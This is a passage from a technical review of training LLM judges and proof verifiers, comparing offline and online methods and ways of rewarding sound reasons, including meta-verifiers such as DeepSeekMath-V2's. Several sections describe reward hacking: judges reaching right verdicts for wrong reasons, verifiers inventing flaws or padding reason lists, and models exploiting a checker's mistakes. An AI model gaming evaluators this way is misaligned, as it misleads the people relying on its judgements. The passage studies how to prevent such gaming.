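The closest comparison between DPO and GRPO for judges is between J1 and EvalPlanner, the judge in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*. Both start from the same models and train on the same synthetic pairs. EvalPlanner first writes a plan for judging the question, without seeing the answers, and then carries it out. For each pair, the researchers sampled five plans and had the judge carry out each one eight times, four with the answers in each order. They trained the judge with SFT on correct judgements and then with two rounds of DPO, using new judgements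 from the updated judge in the second round.

| Benchmark | 8B, untrained | 8B, EvalPlanner | 8B, J1 | 70B, untrained | 70B, EvalPlanner | 70B, J1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 56.4 | 55.5 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 54.7 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 68.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
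| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

(RM-Bench tests whether an evaluator notices small errors and ignores style. The last two rows count only pairs judged correctly in both orders.)

At 70 billion parameters, J1 scores higher than EvalPlanner on five of the six benchmarks. EvalPlanner leads by half a point on RewardBench, even though Whitehouse and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which version of J1 to keep, which gave J1 an extra advantage on that benchmark only.

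Averaged over the six benchmarks, the larger model scored 64.6% without training, 72.3% as EvalPlanner and 74.1% as J1, so SFT and DPO achieved about four fifths of the total gain. For the smaller model, the averages were 49.5%, 55.9% and 61.5%, so SFT and DPO achieved only about half of the gain. Online training seems to matter more for weaker judges, although this comparison covers only two model sizes.

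The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of online training, because J1 had no SFT stage and EvalPlanner was partly online itself, having refreshed its judgements once. The planning step probably doesn't explain the gap, because J1 averaged 61.7% with a similar plan-first prompt, almost the same as with its normal prompt. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a more general difference between DPO and GRPO. DPO can learn from outputs of any origin, including another model's, but lowering its loss doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward, which GRPO optimises directly.

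Huang and colleagues compared offline and online training for judges. Their judges first learned from 707 judgements by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. In the offline version, a second model wrote a wrong judgement for each pair that the judge got right, and a right one for each pair that it got wrong. The judge then trained on both sets of judgements with DPO and SFT combined. In the online version, the judge trained with GRPO. The online version scored higher on RewardBench, with 84.1% against 83.2% for Llama-3-8B and 85.3% against 83.3% for Qwen2.5-7B.

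These leads of 0.9 and 2.0 points are small compared with the effects of other choices. Scores fell by about two points when the offline pairs came from ordinary sampling instead of the second model. PPO, which is also an online method, reached only 73.2% with Llama. When the judges started from DeepSeek-R1's very long full reasoning instead of its short final explanation, the offline version scored higher, at 81.4% against 78.7% for the online one.

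In the J4R comparison, GRPO raised the JudgeBench score while SFT and DPO lowered it. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of online training, because the judgements used for SFT and DPO came from a different model, Llama-3.1-70B. Xu, Zhou and colleagues suggest that those judgements were too unlike the judge's own and that Llama-3.1-70B was a fairly weak judge of reasoning. A fairer test would have used DPO pairs built from the judge's own attempts.

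### Online training or better data

*JURIST* offers a rough way to separate the two, because its researchers measured a small judge after each stage of training. The figures are the percentage of 131 programming problems for which the judge picked a program that passed every test:

| Stage (Qwen3-1.7B) | All problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.9 | 62.0 |
| After SFT | 82.4 | 67.2 |
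| After GRPO | 83.2 | 68.5 |
| After GRPO with learned data weights | 84.4 | 71.5 |

Picking at random would score 76.0% on all problems, and a perfect judge would score 87.0%. SFT produced more than half of the improvement. GRPO added 0.8 points, which is less than the variation between repeated tests of the same judge. Reweighting the training examples added another 1.2 points.

To set the weights, the researchers kept a small separate set of newer and harder problems, with candidate programs from stronger models. During training, a group of examples gained weight if learning from it improved the judge on that set. Simply adding the newer problems to the training data did not help. *JURIST* also includes judges trained with DPO, but these started from a different model with 14 billion parameters, so we cannot tell from them whether DPO or GRPO is better.

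Other results suggest that the data matters at least as much as the algorithm. When Huang and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, an older set of human preferences, instead of HelpSteer2, their best RewardBench scores were about three points lower, a larger difference than the one between offline and online training. The data also determines which kinds of judging improve. J4R's training on reasoning questions lowered CompassJudger-7B's score on a test of helpfulness and harmlessness from 83.3% to 77.8%. The same training raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a weaker judge, from 72.4% to 76.5%.

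The starting model can matter more than how a judge is trained, as it did for the judge built on gpt-oss-20B. Qwen3-8B scored 65.5% on PPE correctness with no judge training, while the J1 judge of the same size, built on the older Llama-3.1-8B, reached 59.2% after training. Among judges built on the same model, online training usually gains one to three points over a carefully built offline method, and sometimes more for small judges.

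## Rewarding sound reasons as well as right verdicts

A judge can earn a reward for the right verdict while giving the wrong reasons. Suppose it finds the real difference between two answers in 60 of 100 pairs and guesses on the other 40. It gets about 80 verdicts right, 60 by finding the difference and 20 by luck, so about a quarter of its rewards reinforce reasons that missed the real difference.

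Real judges do about as badly as this imaginary one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' reasons with those in HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explain in writing why they prefer one answer to another. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer, its reasons were flawed 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a trained judge with 7 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, where the answers are much harder to guess, right answers with invalid working were extremely rare.

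### How often verifiers reject a proof for the wrong reason

The same thing happens with pass-or-fail verdicts. For the benchmark *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026), experts with PhD-level training in mathematics checked 888 proofs written by language models. One proof tries to show that, of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. It derives a condition that any shortest curve must meet, finds that only circles meet it, and concludes in step 9 that the circle is the shortest. But it never shows that a shortest curve exists, and the experts marked this omission as a fatal error. They also noted a harmless sign error in step 5. A verifier that rejects the proof because of the sign error, or because of a flaw it has made up, still gives the right verdict.

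The benchmark reports three measures. The true positive rate (TPR) is the percentage of valid proofs that a verifier accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the percentage of invalid proofs that it rejects. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean:

Balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR).

A verifier that accepts everything has a TPR of 100 and a TNR of 0, so its balanced F1 is 0.

Kong and colleagues scored eleven models twice, first on their verdicts alone and then on their reasons as well. In the second scoring, a meta-verifier compared each judgement with the expert's analysis. A wrong verdict earned 0. A model that correctly rejected an invalid proof earned 1 if it found every error that mattered and invented no important ones, 0.75 if it found the fatal error but missed lesser ones or added a few false ones, and 0.5 if its reasons were weak or wrong.

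Checking the reasons lowered the average TNR from 57.5 to 45.2 and the average balanced F1 from 66.8 to 57.8. These drops understate how common the problem is, because a correct rejection keeps at least half its credit even when its reasons are wrong. For the average TNR to fall this far, at least 43% of correct rejections must have lost some credit, though some of those only missed a minor error.

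### Matching the judge's reasons to human reasons

The most direct remedy is to compare the judge's reasons with those of people. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to split the human explanations in HelpSteer3 into lists of separate, concrete points. In one item, a user wants adverts for a game called Tips, within a limit of 100. The human list has four points: Answer A never names the game, uses hashtags and runs over 100 characters, while Answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly chose B. However, o3 found three of the four points, while o3-mini found none and instead praised B's emojis and the claim in B's heading that its adverts were under 100 characters.

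During training, the judge lists its reasons in order of importance, and another model matches them to the human points. Each reason can match only one point, so a single vague complaint can't count for several. The reward is

R = V × AP,

where V is 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. AP is average precision, a measure from research on search engines. At each position in the list where a reason matches, it takes the share of reasons up to that point that matched. It then adds up these shares and divides by the number of human points. If a judge of the adverts lists four reasons and the first, second and fourth match, AP is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/4 = 0.69. If the first reason is the one that doesn't match, AP is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/4 = 0.48. A right verdict with no matching reasons earns nothing.

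The formula can reward an extra reason at the end of the list if it matches and doesn't penalize it otherwise, so a judge can gain by listing more reasons, true or false. The published results don't show whether judges learned to do this, but Wang, Wang and colleagues avoided a similar reward, based only on the share of human points found, because it tended to cause reward hacking.

The verdict still has to be part of the reward. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, judges began to give verdicts that contradicted their reasons.

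Before training, the judge found 25% of the points humans had made on a test set from HelpSteer3. Training on verdicts alone lowered this to 21%, while the combined reward raised it to 37%. Verdict-only training also raised the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other from 18% to 62%. The researchers explain that checking evidence takes effort and barely affects the reward, so the judge learns to rely on easier cues. On creative writing, which had separate annotators, the combined reward mainly prevented a decline. The judge found 24% of the points before training, 17% after training on verdicts alone and 25% with the combined reward.

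### Approval by a meta-judge

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler all-or-nothing rule. A judgement scores 1 if its verdict is right and a meta-judge approves its rationale, and 0 otherwise. The meta-judge reads a reference explanation, picks out the factors that decided the comparison, and checks whether the judge named them. If the reference identifies a calculation error in an answer and the judge only criticises the answer's tone, the judgement scores 0.

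Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references. For HelpSteer3, it merged the comments of several human reviewers into one explanation. Most of the other training data had only a label, so the researchers told Gemini which answer had won and asked it to explain why. This makes references easy to produce, but the explanation may not be the reason people preferred the answer. If the label is wrong, Gemini still has to justify it.

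Lai and colleagues measure spurious correctness, the share of right verdicts whose rationale the meta-judge rejects. On HelpSteer3, training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5% but also its spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. With R-Align, accuracy reached 76.3% and spurious correctness fell to 29.2%. The harm from verdict-only training was less clear for the 8-billion-parameter judge, whose spurious correctness on the same test fell from 45.8% to 44.6%.

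These rates depend heavily on how they are measured. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on HelpSteer3 is 12.4% here, less than half of the 26% that Wang, Wang and colleagues found. Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest rate, 5.6%, but it also wrote the references and served as the meta-judge in the tests. Its decisions agree fairly well with people's, with an F1 score of 0.90 on 53 judgements. For training, the researchers instead used gpt-oss-120b, a cheaper open model from OpenAI, whose decisions they compared with Gemini's but not with people's.

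Scoring against a fixed reference can also penalise a judge for giving a good reason that the reference doesn't mention. Lai and colleagues respond that the strongest models rarely disagree with the references, which suggests that most comparisons depend on the same few facts. This is plausible for errors of fact or calculation, but less so for stories or advice, where two readers can prefer the same answer for different reasons.

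Better reasons seem to make a judge more useful for training other models. Lai and colleagues used several judges to train copies of Qwen3-8B, then compared the resulting policies' average scores with the judges' scores on HelpSteer3. The correlation was 0.37 for the judges' accuracy and 0.95 for the share of judgements with both a right verdict and an approved rationale. However, there were few judges, and their accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%, a narrow range that limits how well accuracy could predict the policies' scores. In the direct comparison of 14-billion-parameter judges, policies trained with the R-Align judge averaged 61.7, and those trained with the verdict-only judge averaged 59.4.

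### Scoring reasons without a reference explanation

DeCert is the method from *Judging the Justification* that ranks judgements for DPO by verdict and then by rationale. It needs a reference verdict but no reference explanation. Sun and colleagues calculate the quality of a rationale from three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Soundness** measures whether the claims in the rationale are true and follow from one another. A conclusion is only as sound as the weakest claim it rests on.
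- **Coverage** measures how many of the important differences between the answers the rationale mentions. A language model lists these differences without reading the judgement.
- **Decision support** measures whether the verdict would hold even if every criterion that the rationale leaves open went the other way.

For example, science questions give correctness a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. If a rationale shows that Answer A is better on the first two but doesn't settle the other two, the worst case for A is that Answer B is better on both of those, which gives 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. This still favours A on a scale from −1 to 1, and it converts to a decision support score of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1.

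The overall quality is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a high score on one can't fully make up for a low score on another. In one example, a question asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly says 6.62 hours. Answer B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply, and gets about five minutes. Two judgements both choose A:

| Rationale | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall |
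|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies B's conversion error | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Calls "about 5 minutes" correct and prefers A's presentation | 0.232 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.488 |

A verdict reward treats these judgements as equal, while DeCert trains the judge to prefer the first.

To test the scoring, Sun and colleagues edited 2,000 judgements and checked whether the overall score dropped. It dropped in 92.0% of cases when they reversed the verdict, 89.5% when they replaced evidence with made-up claims, and 67.4% when they removed key points. It also dropped in 20.5% of cases when they added true but irrelevant details, and in 16.5% when they added a true point in favour of the losing answer, so judges are sometimes marked down for fairly acknowledging the other side.

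Coverage is the weakest of the three scores. Across 500 examples, the model-written lists of important differences included only 29% of the issues that people had noted, and 32% of the listed items matched an issue in the human notes. GPT-4o, a more expensive model, found 30% of the human-noted issues. The human notes are also incomplete, but a judge may still lose marks for omitting a trivial issue and lose none for missing one that people thought decisive.

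Despite this, the judges improved on tests that didn't use DeCert's own scores. On the test from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, which measures how well a judge's reasons match human ones, average precision rose from 0.21 to 0.26, although DeCert's training used no human reasons. Sun and colleagues also edited answers to change an important issue, for example by altering the evidence behind it. A Llama-3.1-8B judge updated its assessment of that issue in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% after. This shows that the rationale responds to what the answers contain but, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, not that the verdict depends on the rationale. The same uncertainty applies to the other methods, because they all reward what the judge writes, which may not reflect how it decides.

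### How much better the verdicts become

Each project compared its method with training on verdicts alone, starting from the same model:

| Method | Starting model | Test | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching human reasons | Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| | | JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| | | JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |
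| Approval by a meta-judge | Qwen3-14B | HelpSteer3 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
| | | RewardBench 2, as pairs | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| | | PPE Preference | 65.7 | 65.7 |
| Scoring without a reference | Llama-3.1-8B | RM-Bench | 63.3 | 67.0 |
| | Qwen3-8B | RM-Bench | 73.5 | 76.2 |

The gains are smallest on the tests of human preference, HelpSteer3 and PPE Preference, and largest on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively wrong. This would make sense if rewarding reasons mainly teaches a judge to look for errors. The rows don't show which method is best, because the projects used different models and data. Sun and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter R-Align judge directly. It scored 72.8% on RM-Bench, below both their DeCert judge and their verdict-only judge built on Qwen3-8B, but it was also trained on different data.

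An outside test of the first method was less favourable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, had 60,000 training pairs, 12,000 of them with human explanations. They trained one judge with a reward for matching the human reasons on those 12,000 pairs, and another with a reward for correct verdicts on all 60,000. Over seven benchmarks, both judges averaged 65.9% when built on Qwen3-4B. When built on Gemma3-12B, the judge trained on reasons averaged 66.6% and the verdict-only judge 67.4%. Training on human reasons for a fifth of the pairs therefore gave about the same scores as training on verdicts for all of them. Li and colleagues didn't train a verdict-only judge on the same 12,000 pairs, so it is unclear whether the reasons helped or the extra pairs added little.

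### Why an expert's analysis makes checking easier

In the AdvancedMathBench tests, the meta-verifier assessed how well a judgement matched the expert analysis, and it agreed with experts 96.7% of the time. The meta-verifier was gpt-oss-120b, which is poor at checking proofs on its own. As one of the eleven verifiers, it rejected only 38.7% of invalid proofs, and it could prove 2.2% of the benchmark's doctoral-level problems.

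It did so well as a meta-verifier because it was given the expert's analysis. To assess a judgement of the circle proof without help, a model has to notice that nobody has shown that a shortest curve exists. With the analysis, it only has to check whether the judgement contains the same objection to step 9. The prompt tells it to treat the analysis as the truth and not to grade the proof again. A meta-verifier without a reference, like the one in DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system for mathematical proofs, has to find the flaws in a proof itself, which is harder.

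Wang, Wang and colleagues measured the difference directly on 49 judgements that they had labelled as sound or unsound. Each model first assessed the judgements alone, and then compared their main points with those in the human explanation:

| Meta-judge | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy with the human explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 49 | 86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 73 |

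The sample is small, but the gains are large, and the weakest model with an explanation matched the strongest model without one. This is good evidence for the point about premise 4, that a meta-evaluator can be less capable than the judge if it has better information.

The reference also limits what the judge can learn. If a verifier finds a real error that the expert missed, the meta-verifier counts it as a false alarm. High agreement with experts does not show that the expert's analysis is right, because it measures only agreement about whether two analyses match.

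Kong and colleagues used the same meta-verifier to train a verifier with GRPO, starting from a model with 35 billion parameters. The reward was the scale from 0 to 1 described above. On 94 held-out proofs, scored on verdicts alone, the training methods compared as follows:

| Training | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
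| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| Full system | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

Rewarding reasons raised the TNR by 4.8 points over the verdict reward, a difference of fewer than five proofs on this test. Most of the remaining gain came from more expert annotations, from adding corrected proofs to give the verifier enough valid examples, and from accepting a proof only if all eight separate checks passed it. The full system beat GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, which scored 70.6.

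### What reference explanations cost

Training this verifier took about 2,000 expert annotations. For each, someone with PhD-level training had to read a whole proof, find the first fatal error, list the smaller errors before it, and explain what was wrong. Doubtful cases went to further discussion. A verdict alone would also require reading the proof, but not locating and explaining each error. Everyday questions require less expertise, and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* argues that asking for reasons adds little work there, since it already helps annotators judge carefully. But most existing datasets lack explanations, so using the paper's method on them means going back to collect some.

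In some tasks, the judge can give its reason in a form that a program can check. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), a verifier for images, marks an error by drawing a box around it, and a fixed rule compares the box with the known location of the error. Someone still has to mark the true location, but no language model has to interpret an explanation.

Another way to save money is to train a model on a small number of human explanations and use it to assess reasons elsewhere. Li and colleagues train one model to list the points that a good judgement of a pair should cover, and another to mark each point as covered, missing or wrong. The first examples come from human explanations for 12,000 pairs. On the other 48,000, the list-writing model gets a higher reward when its lists give higher scores to judgements with right verdicts than to those with wrong ones. The resulting judges averaged 69.2% with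 Qwen3-4B and 70.3% with Gemma3-12B, about three points above judges trained with the verdict reward.

This gain depended on continuing to train the list-writing model. When Li and colleagues stopped training it after the human examples, the Gemma judge averaged 66.7%, slightly below the 67.4% it averaged with the verdict reward. What the list-writing model had learned from 12,000 explanations did not carry over well enough to the rest of the data, and the further training that corrected this relied largely on known verdicts.

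## Training a second evaluator to check the first

Developers can compare a judge's reasons with an expert's analysis only on items that an expert has analysed. To check reasons on new items, they can train another model. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and a verifier's analysis of the proof, but no expert's analysis.

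### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trains its verifier

1. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a language model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for one with a fatal error or gap.
2. A verifier reads a proof, describes any flaws, and gives its own score. If the experts' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earns 1 − |s′ − s|, provided its output has the right format.
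3. Experts read this verifier's analyses and score them 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score.
4. A meta-verifier learns to predict the experts' scores for the analyses, with the same kind of reward as in step 2.
5. The verifier trains again with a new reward:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_score is the reward from step 2 and R_meta is the meta-verifier's score for the analysis. In this last step, the verifier also trains on the experts' scores for analyses, so the finished model can do both jobs.

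Without R_meta, a verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by inventing a flaw and giving the right score. The meta-verifier's instructions set R_meta to 0 if every reported flaw is invented, and to 0.5 if only some are or if the flaws are real but the score doesn't fit them.

The circle proof from the previous section never shows that a shortest curve exists, which is a fatal gap, so its correct score is 0. If the meta-verifier follows its instructions, five possible analyses of this proof earn the following:

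| Analysis | Score given | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the gap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a flaw in a correct step | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds the gap but calls it minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Finds the gap and also invents a flaw | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports no flaw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, R_meta is 1 because the meta-verifier's instructions require it to accept any analysis that reports no flaws, even if the proof has obvious errors. Only the experts' score for the proof makes the reward zero.

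The formula also affects how readily the verifier reports minor flaws. If a proof's correct score is 0.5, an analysis that reports no flaws and gives a score of 1 still earns 0.5. Reporting a doubtful flaw and giving 0.5 earns 1 if the flaw is real and 0 if it isn't. On such proofs, reporting a flaw has the higher expected reward only if the verifier assigns it more than a 50% chance of being real. This discourages false alarms, but it may also train the verifier to leave some minor errors unreported.

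Multiplying the rewards also means that a verifier that often gets the score wrong learns little about reasons, because a completely wrong score makes the reward zero however good the reasons are. *OmniVerifier-M1*, the project on verifying images, gives a mathematical argument for this and tests separate rewards. It trains the verifier to give a verdict on all images and to locate the error on a second copy of the faulty ones. The accuracy of a verifier built on Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 65.4% to 67.1% with multiplied rewards and to 68.0% with separate ones.

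Wang, Wang and colleagues found the opposite for judges of text. Averaged over seven tests, their judge scored 63.4% when it could get a bonus for good reasons only if its verdict was right, and 62.8% when it could get the bonus even if its verdict was wrong. The difference is under one point in both studies, so this choice probably doesn't matter much.

### How much the analyses improved

With meta-verification in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while the accuracy of its proof scores stayed the same.

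However, the meta-verifier measured this rise. Training had rewarded the verifier for high scores from the meta-verifier, so some increase was likely even if the verifier had only learned to exploit the meta-verifier's mistakes. Reporting fewer flaws could also raise the average, because an analysis that reports none counts as reasonable. But the verifier's own scores stayed as accurate as before, which suggests that it didn't simply stop reporting flaws. Expert scores for the new analyses would be better evidence, but Shao and colleagues don't report any.

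A learned checker can also become less accurate as the judge it checks changes. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a meta-evaluator, MetaRM, on items with human explanations. It learned to predict the reward a judgement would get when compared with the human explanation, and then scored reasons on items that had only a reference verdict. When the researchers trained MetaRM only once, its accuracy gradually fell as the judge's critiques changed.

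They solved this by updating MetaRM at every training step, using the judge's latest critiques of the items that had human explanations. MetaRM then stayed accurate, and on the main tests the judge did about as well as one trained with human explanations for every item. The extra updates made each training step 26% longer for a judge with 7 billion parameters and 17% longer for one with 32 billion. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier first learned from analyses written by an early verifier, so it may also have been less accurate on those written by later versions.

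### Labelling proofs without experts

Shao and colleagues built the verifier to train a proof generator, a model that writes proofs and earns the verifier's score as its reward. As the generator improves, its errors become harder to spot, and the verifier needs new labelled proofs to keep up. Experts labelled these at first, with the verifier's analyses to help them. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the experts entirely:

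1. The verifier writes *n* separate analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the model writes *m* meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm it.
3. If at least *k* valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no reported flaw survives the check, the proof gets a 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

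Suppose *n* is 8, *m* is 5 and *k* is 2. Five analyses of the circle proof find nothing wrong, two find the fatal gap and give 0, and one gives 0.5 for the harmless sign error. If at least three of the five meta-verifications confirm each analysis that found the gap, the proof gets a 0. A majority vote among the eight analyses would have accepted it.

The procedure therefore works even when a single analysis usually misses the flaw. If each analysis has an independent 20% chance of finding it, at least two of eight analyses will find it about half the time, and at least two of 32 will find it 99% of the time. Rejecting a proof after any objection would also catch flaws, but it would reject many valid proofs too, so the procedure uses meta-verifications to remove mistaken objections.

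Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements, but give no figure. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about a different procedure, which has no meta-verifier. Three language models gave each proof five verdicts in total, and the researchers kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. They sorted the proofs into 30 groups by the source of the problem, the prompting method and the model that wrote them, and had people check a sample from each group.

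Twelve of the 30 groups failed this check, so even unanimous verdicts from several models were often not reliable enough. In the other 18, the labels matched human judgments 94.3% of the time on average. The whole check took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours or more for labelling every proof by hand. But requiring unanimity discards the proofs on which verdicts differ, and these are often the subtle cases that DeepSeek's procedure is designed to keep.

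Yang, Wang and colleagues then trained verifiers by rewarding correct verdicts. A separate model withheld the reward if the reasoning was repetitive or garbled, but it didn't check the mathematics. The 32-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 human-labelled proofs. A verifier's verdicts can therefore become much more accurate without a meta-verifier, although this result doesn't show whether its reasons improved too.

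### Rewarding a model for admitting errors

Before this training, the proof generator tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws in them. Shao and colleagues therefore had it write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, and rewarded both. For output in the right format, the reward is

R = 0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta.

R_proof is the verifier's score for the proof. R_score measures how close the generator's own score is to the verifier's, and R_meta is the meta-verification score for the assessment. The main cases work out as follows:

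| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Reports the minor error | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Claims the proof is correct | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 | Reports the fatal error | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | Claims the proof is correct | 0 |

For the same proof, the generator always gets a higher reward for admitting an error than for falsely claiming the proof is correct. It gets an even higher reward for fixing the error, so it has no incentive to write bad proofs and then criticise them accurately.

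These incentives apply only to errors that the verifier detects. If it misses a fatal error and scores the proof 1, the generator gets the full reward for falsely claiming that the proof is correct and only 0.76 for admitting the error. Both models may well miss the same errors, because the generator starts each round as a copy of the verifier.

Expert marking is better evidence that the whole system works. The final model wrote many candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best, and experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the model usually identified real flaws in its own proofs. These results don't show how much meta-verification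 contributed, because the project included no comparison with a model trained without it.

### Is confirming a flaw easier than finding one?

The chain of evaluators stops at two levels because experts provide reference scores for both. The meta-verifier is a learned evaluator, so it needed training (premise 4), and it was trained on the experts' scores for analyses. It can then score analyses that no expert has read. Once automatic labelling replaces the experts, the system depends on how well this scoring generalizes to new proofs.

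Shao and colleagues also argue that reviewing a reported flaw is easier than finding one from scratch, and that models need fewer examples to learn to do it. They present this as an observation from their annotation work and give no measurements. The argument is plausible, because a reviewer may need to examine only one step of a proof to confirm a flaw that could have required examining every step to find.

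*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) divides verification in the same way. A proposer lists possible errors, and a validator checks them one at a time. The paper's results suggest that assessing one proposed error is easier than judging a whole solution. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares this to a human referee, who first suspects a step and then checks whether the problem is real and fatal. It also cites research in which models that couldn't locate an error could often correct it once they were given its location.

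But general-purpose models are not necessarily good at this. In tests by Wang, Wang and colleagues, the best unaided model assessed critiques correctly only 73% of the time. That task was harder in one respect, because a good critique also had to identify the main difference between two answers. The models also had no special training for it, so DeepSeek's trained meta-verifier may do much better.

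For some kinds of flaw, confirming may be nearly as hard as finding:

- **Missing arguments.** To confirm that the circle proof never shows that a shortest curve exists, a checker has to read the whole proof, because the argument could be anywhere in it.
- **Steps that supposedly don't follow.** If a verifier objects that a step is unjustified, the checker has to work out whether it follows, which may take as much mathematics as writing that part of the proof.
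- **Real but harmless omissions.** Kong and colleagues examined 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 had rejected. In 94 cases, it had been too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as a serious error. A meta-verifier can easily confirm that something is missing, but it also needs to know whether the omission matters.

The last difficulty is greatest in research mathematics, where much depends on the conventions of a field. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested a system that expands each step of a proof in detail and re-examines any suspected flaw before rejecting the proof. The system rejected all 10 invalid proofs in the test but also failed to accept 3 of the 11 valid ones. One of these relied on a convention that the model didn't know, a property that specialists in the field take for granted. A second check by the same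 model is unlikely to help in such cases, because the model still lacks that knowledge.

### Flaws that no verifier reports

The claim that confirming is easier applies only to flaws that somebody has reported. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the meta-verifier doesn't look for flaws that the verifier missed. As long as experts label the proofs, their scores penalise the verifier for missing a flaw. Once labelling is automatic, a flawed proof gets a score of 1 if all *n* analyses miss the flaw, and training then rewards the verifier for accepting it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* also depends on flaws being reported, because its validator sees only the errors that the proposer lists.

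Evaluators often miss flaws. In the AdvancedMathBench tests, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs and a much smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, accepted 251. Nearly 90% of these contained faulty reasoning or an incomplete argument. A model can rarely make a type of error and still fail to spot it. Only two of GPT-5.5's own 94 failed proofs had structural errors such as incomplete arguments, but 25 of the invalid proofs it accepted did.

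Running more checks helps only if at least one of them finds the flaw. When Kong and colleagues required all eight checks to pass a proof, their verifier rejected 85.0% of invalid proofs, up from 77.0%. All eight checks missed the flaws in the other 15%. If each check had an independent 77% chance of catching any invalid proof, eight checks would have caught practically all of them. The test had only 94 proofs, but this suggests that a given verifier is very unlikely to detect some flaws, however many times it checks a proof.

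In Sun's test, a standard check of the whole proof also consistently missed two of the ten invalid proofs. Both looked rigorous but contained false mathematics in an area the model didn't know well. Repeating the check didn't help, but expanding each step and checking the source of every theorem exposed both errors.

Adding a third evaluator that only reviewed what the first two had written would not solve this problem, because a shared mistake can easily pass through several levels of review. Wen and colleagues had small models write critiques of critiques. When both inputs were wrong, Qwen2.5-14B reached the right answer 1.6% of the time and Gemma 2 9B 4.8%.

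Labels that are wrong for this reason are systematic errors, the more harmful kind described in the second section, because they all favour proofs with flaws that this verifier can't detect. Having experts check a random sample of the accepted proofs would at least show how common these errors are.

### Filtering judgements when the judge is used

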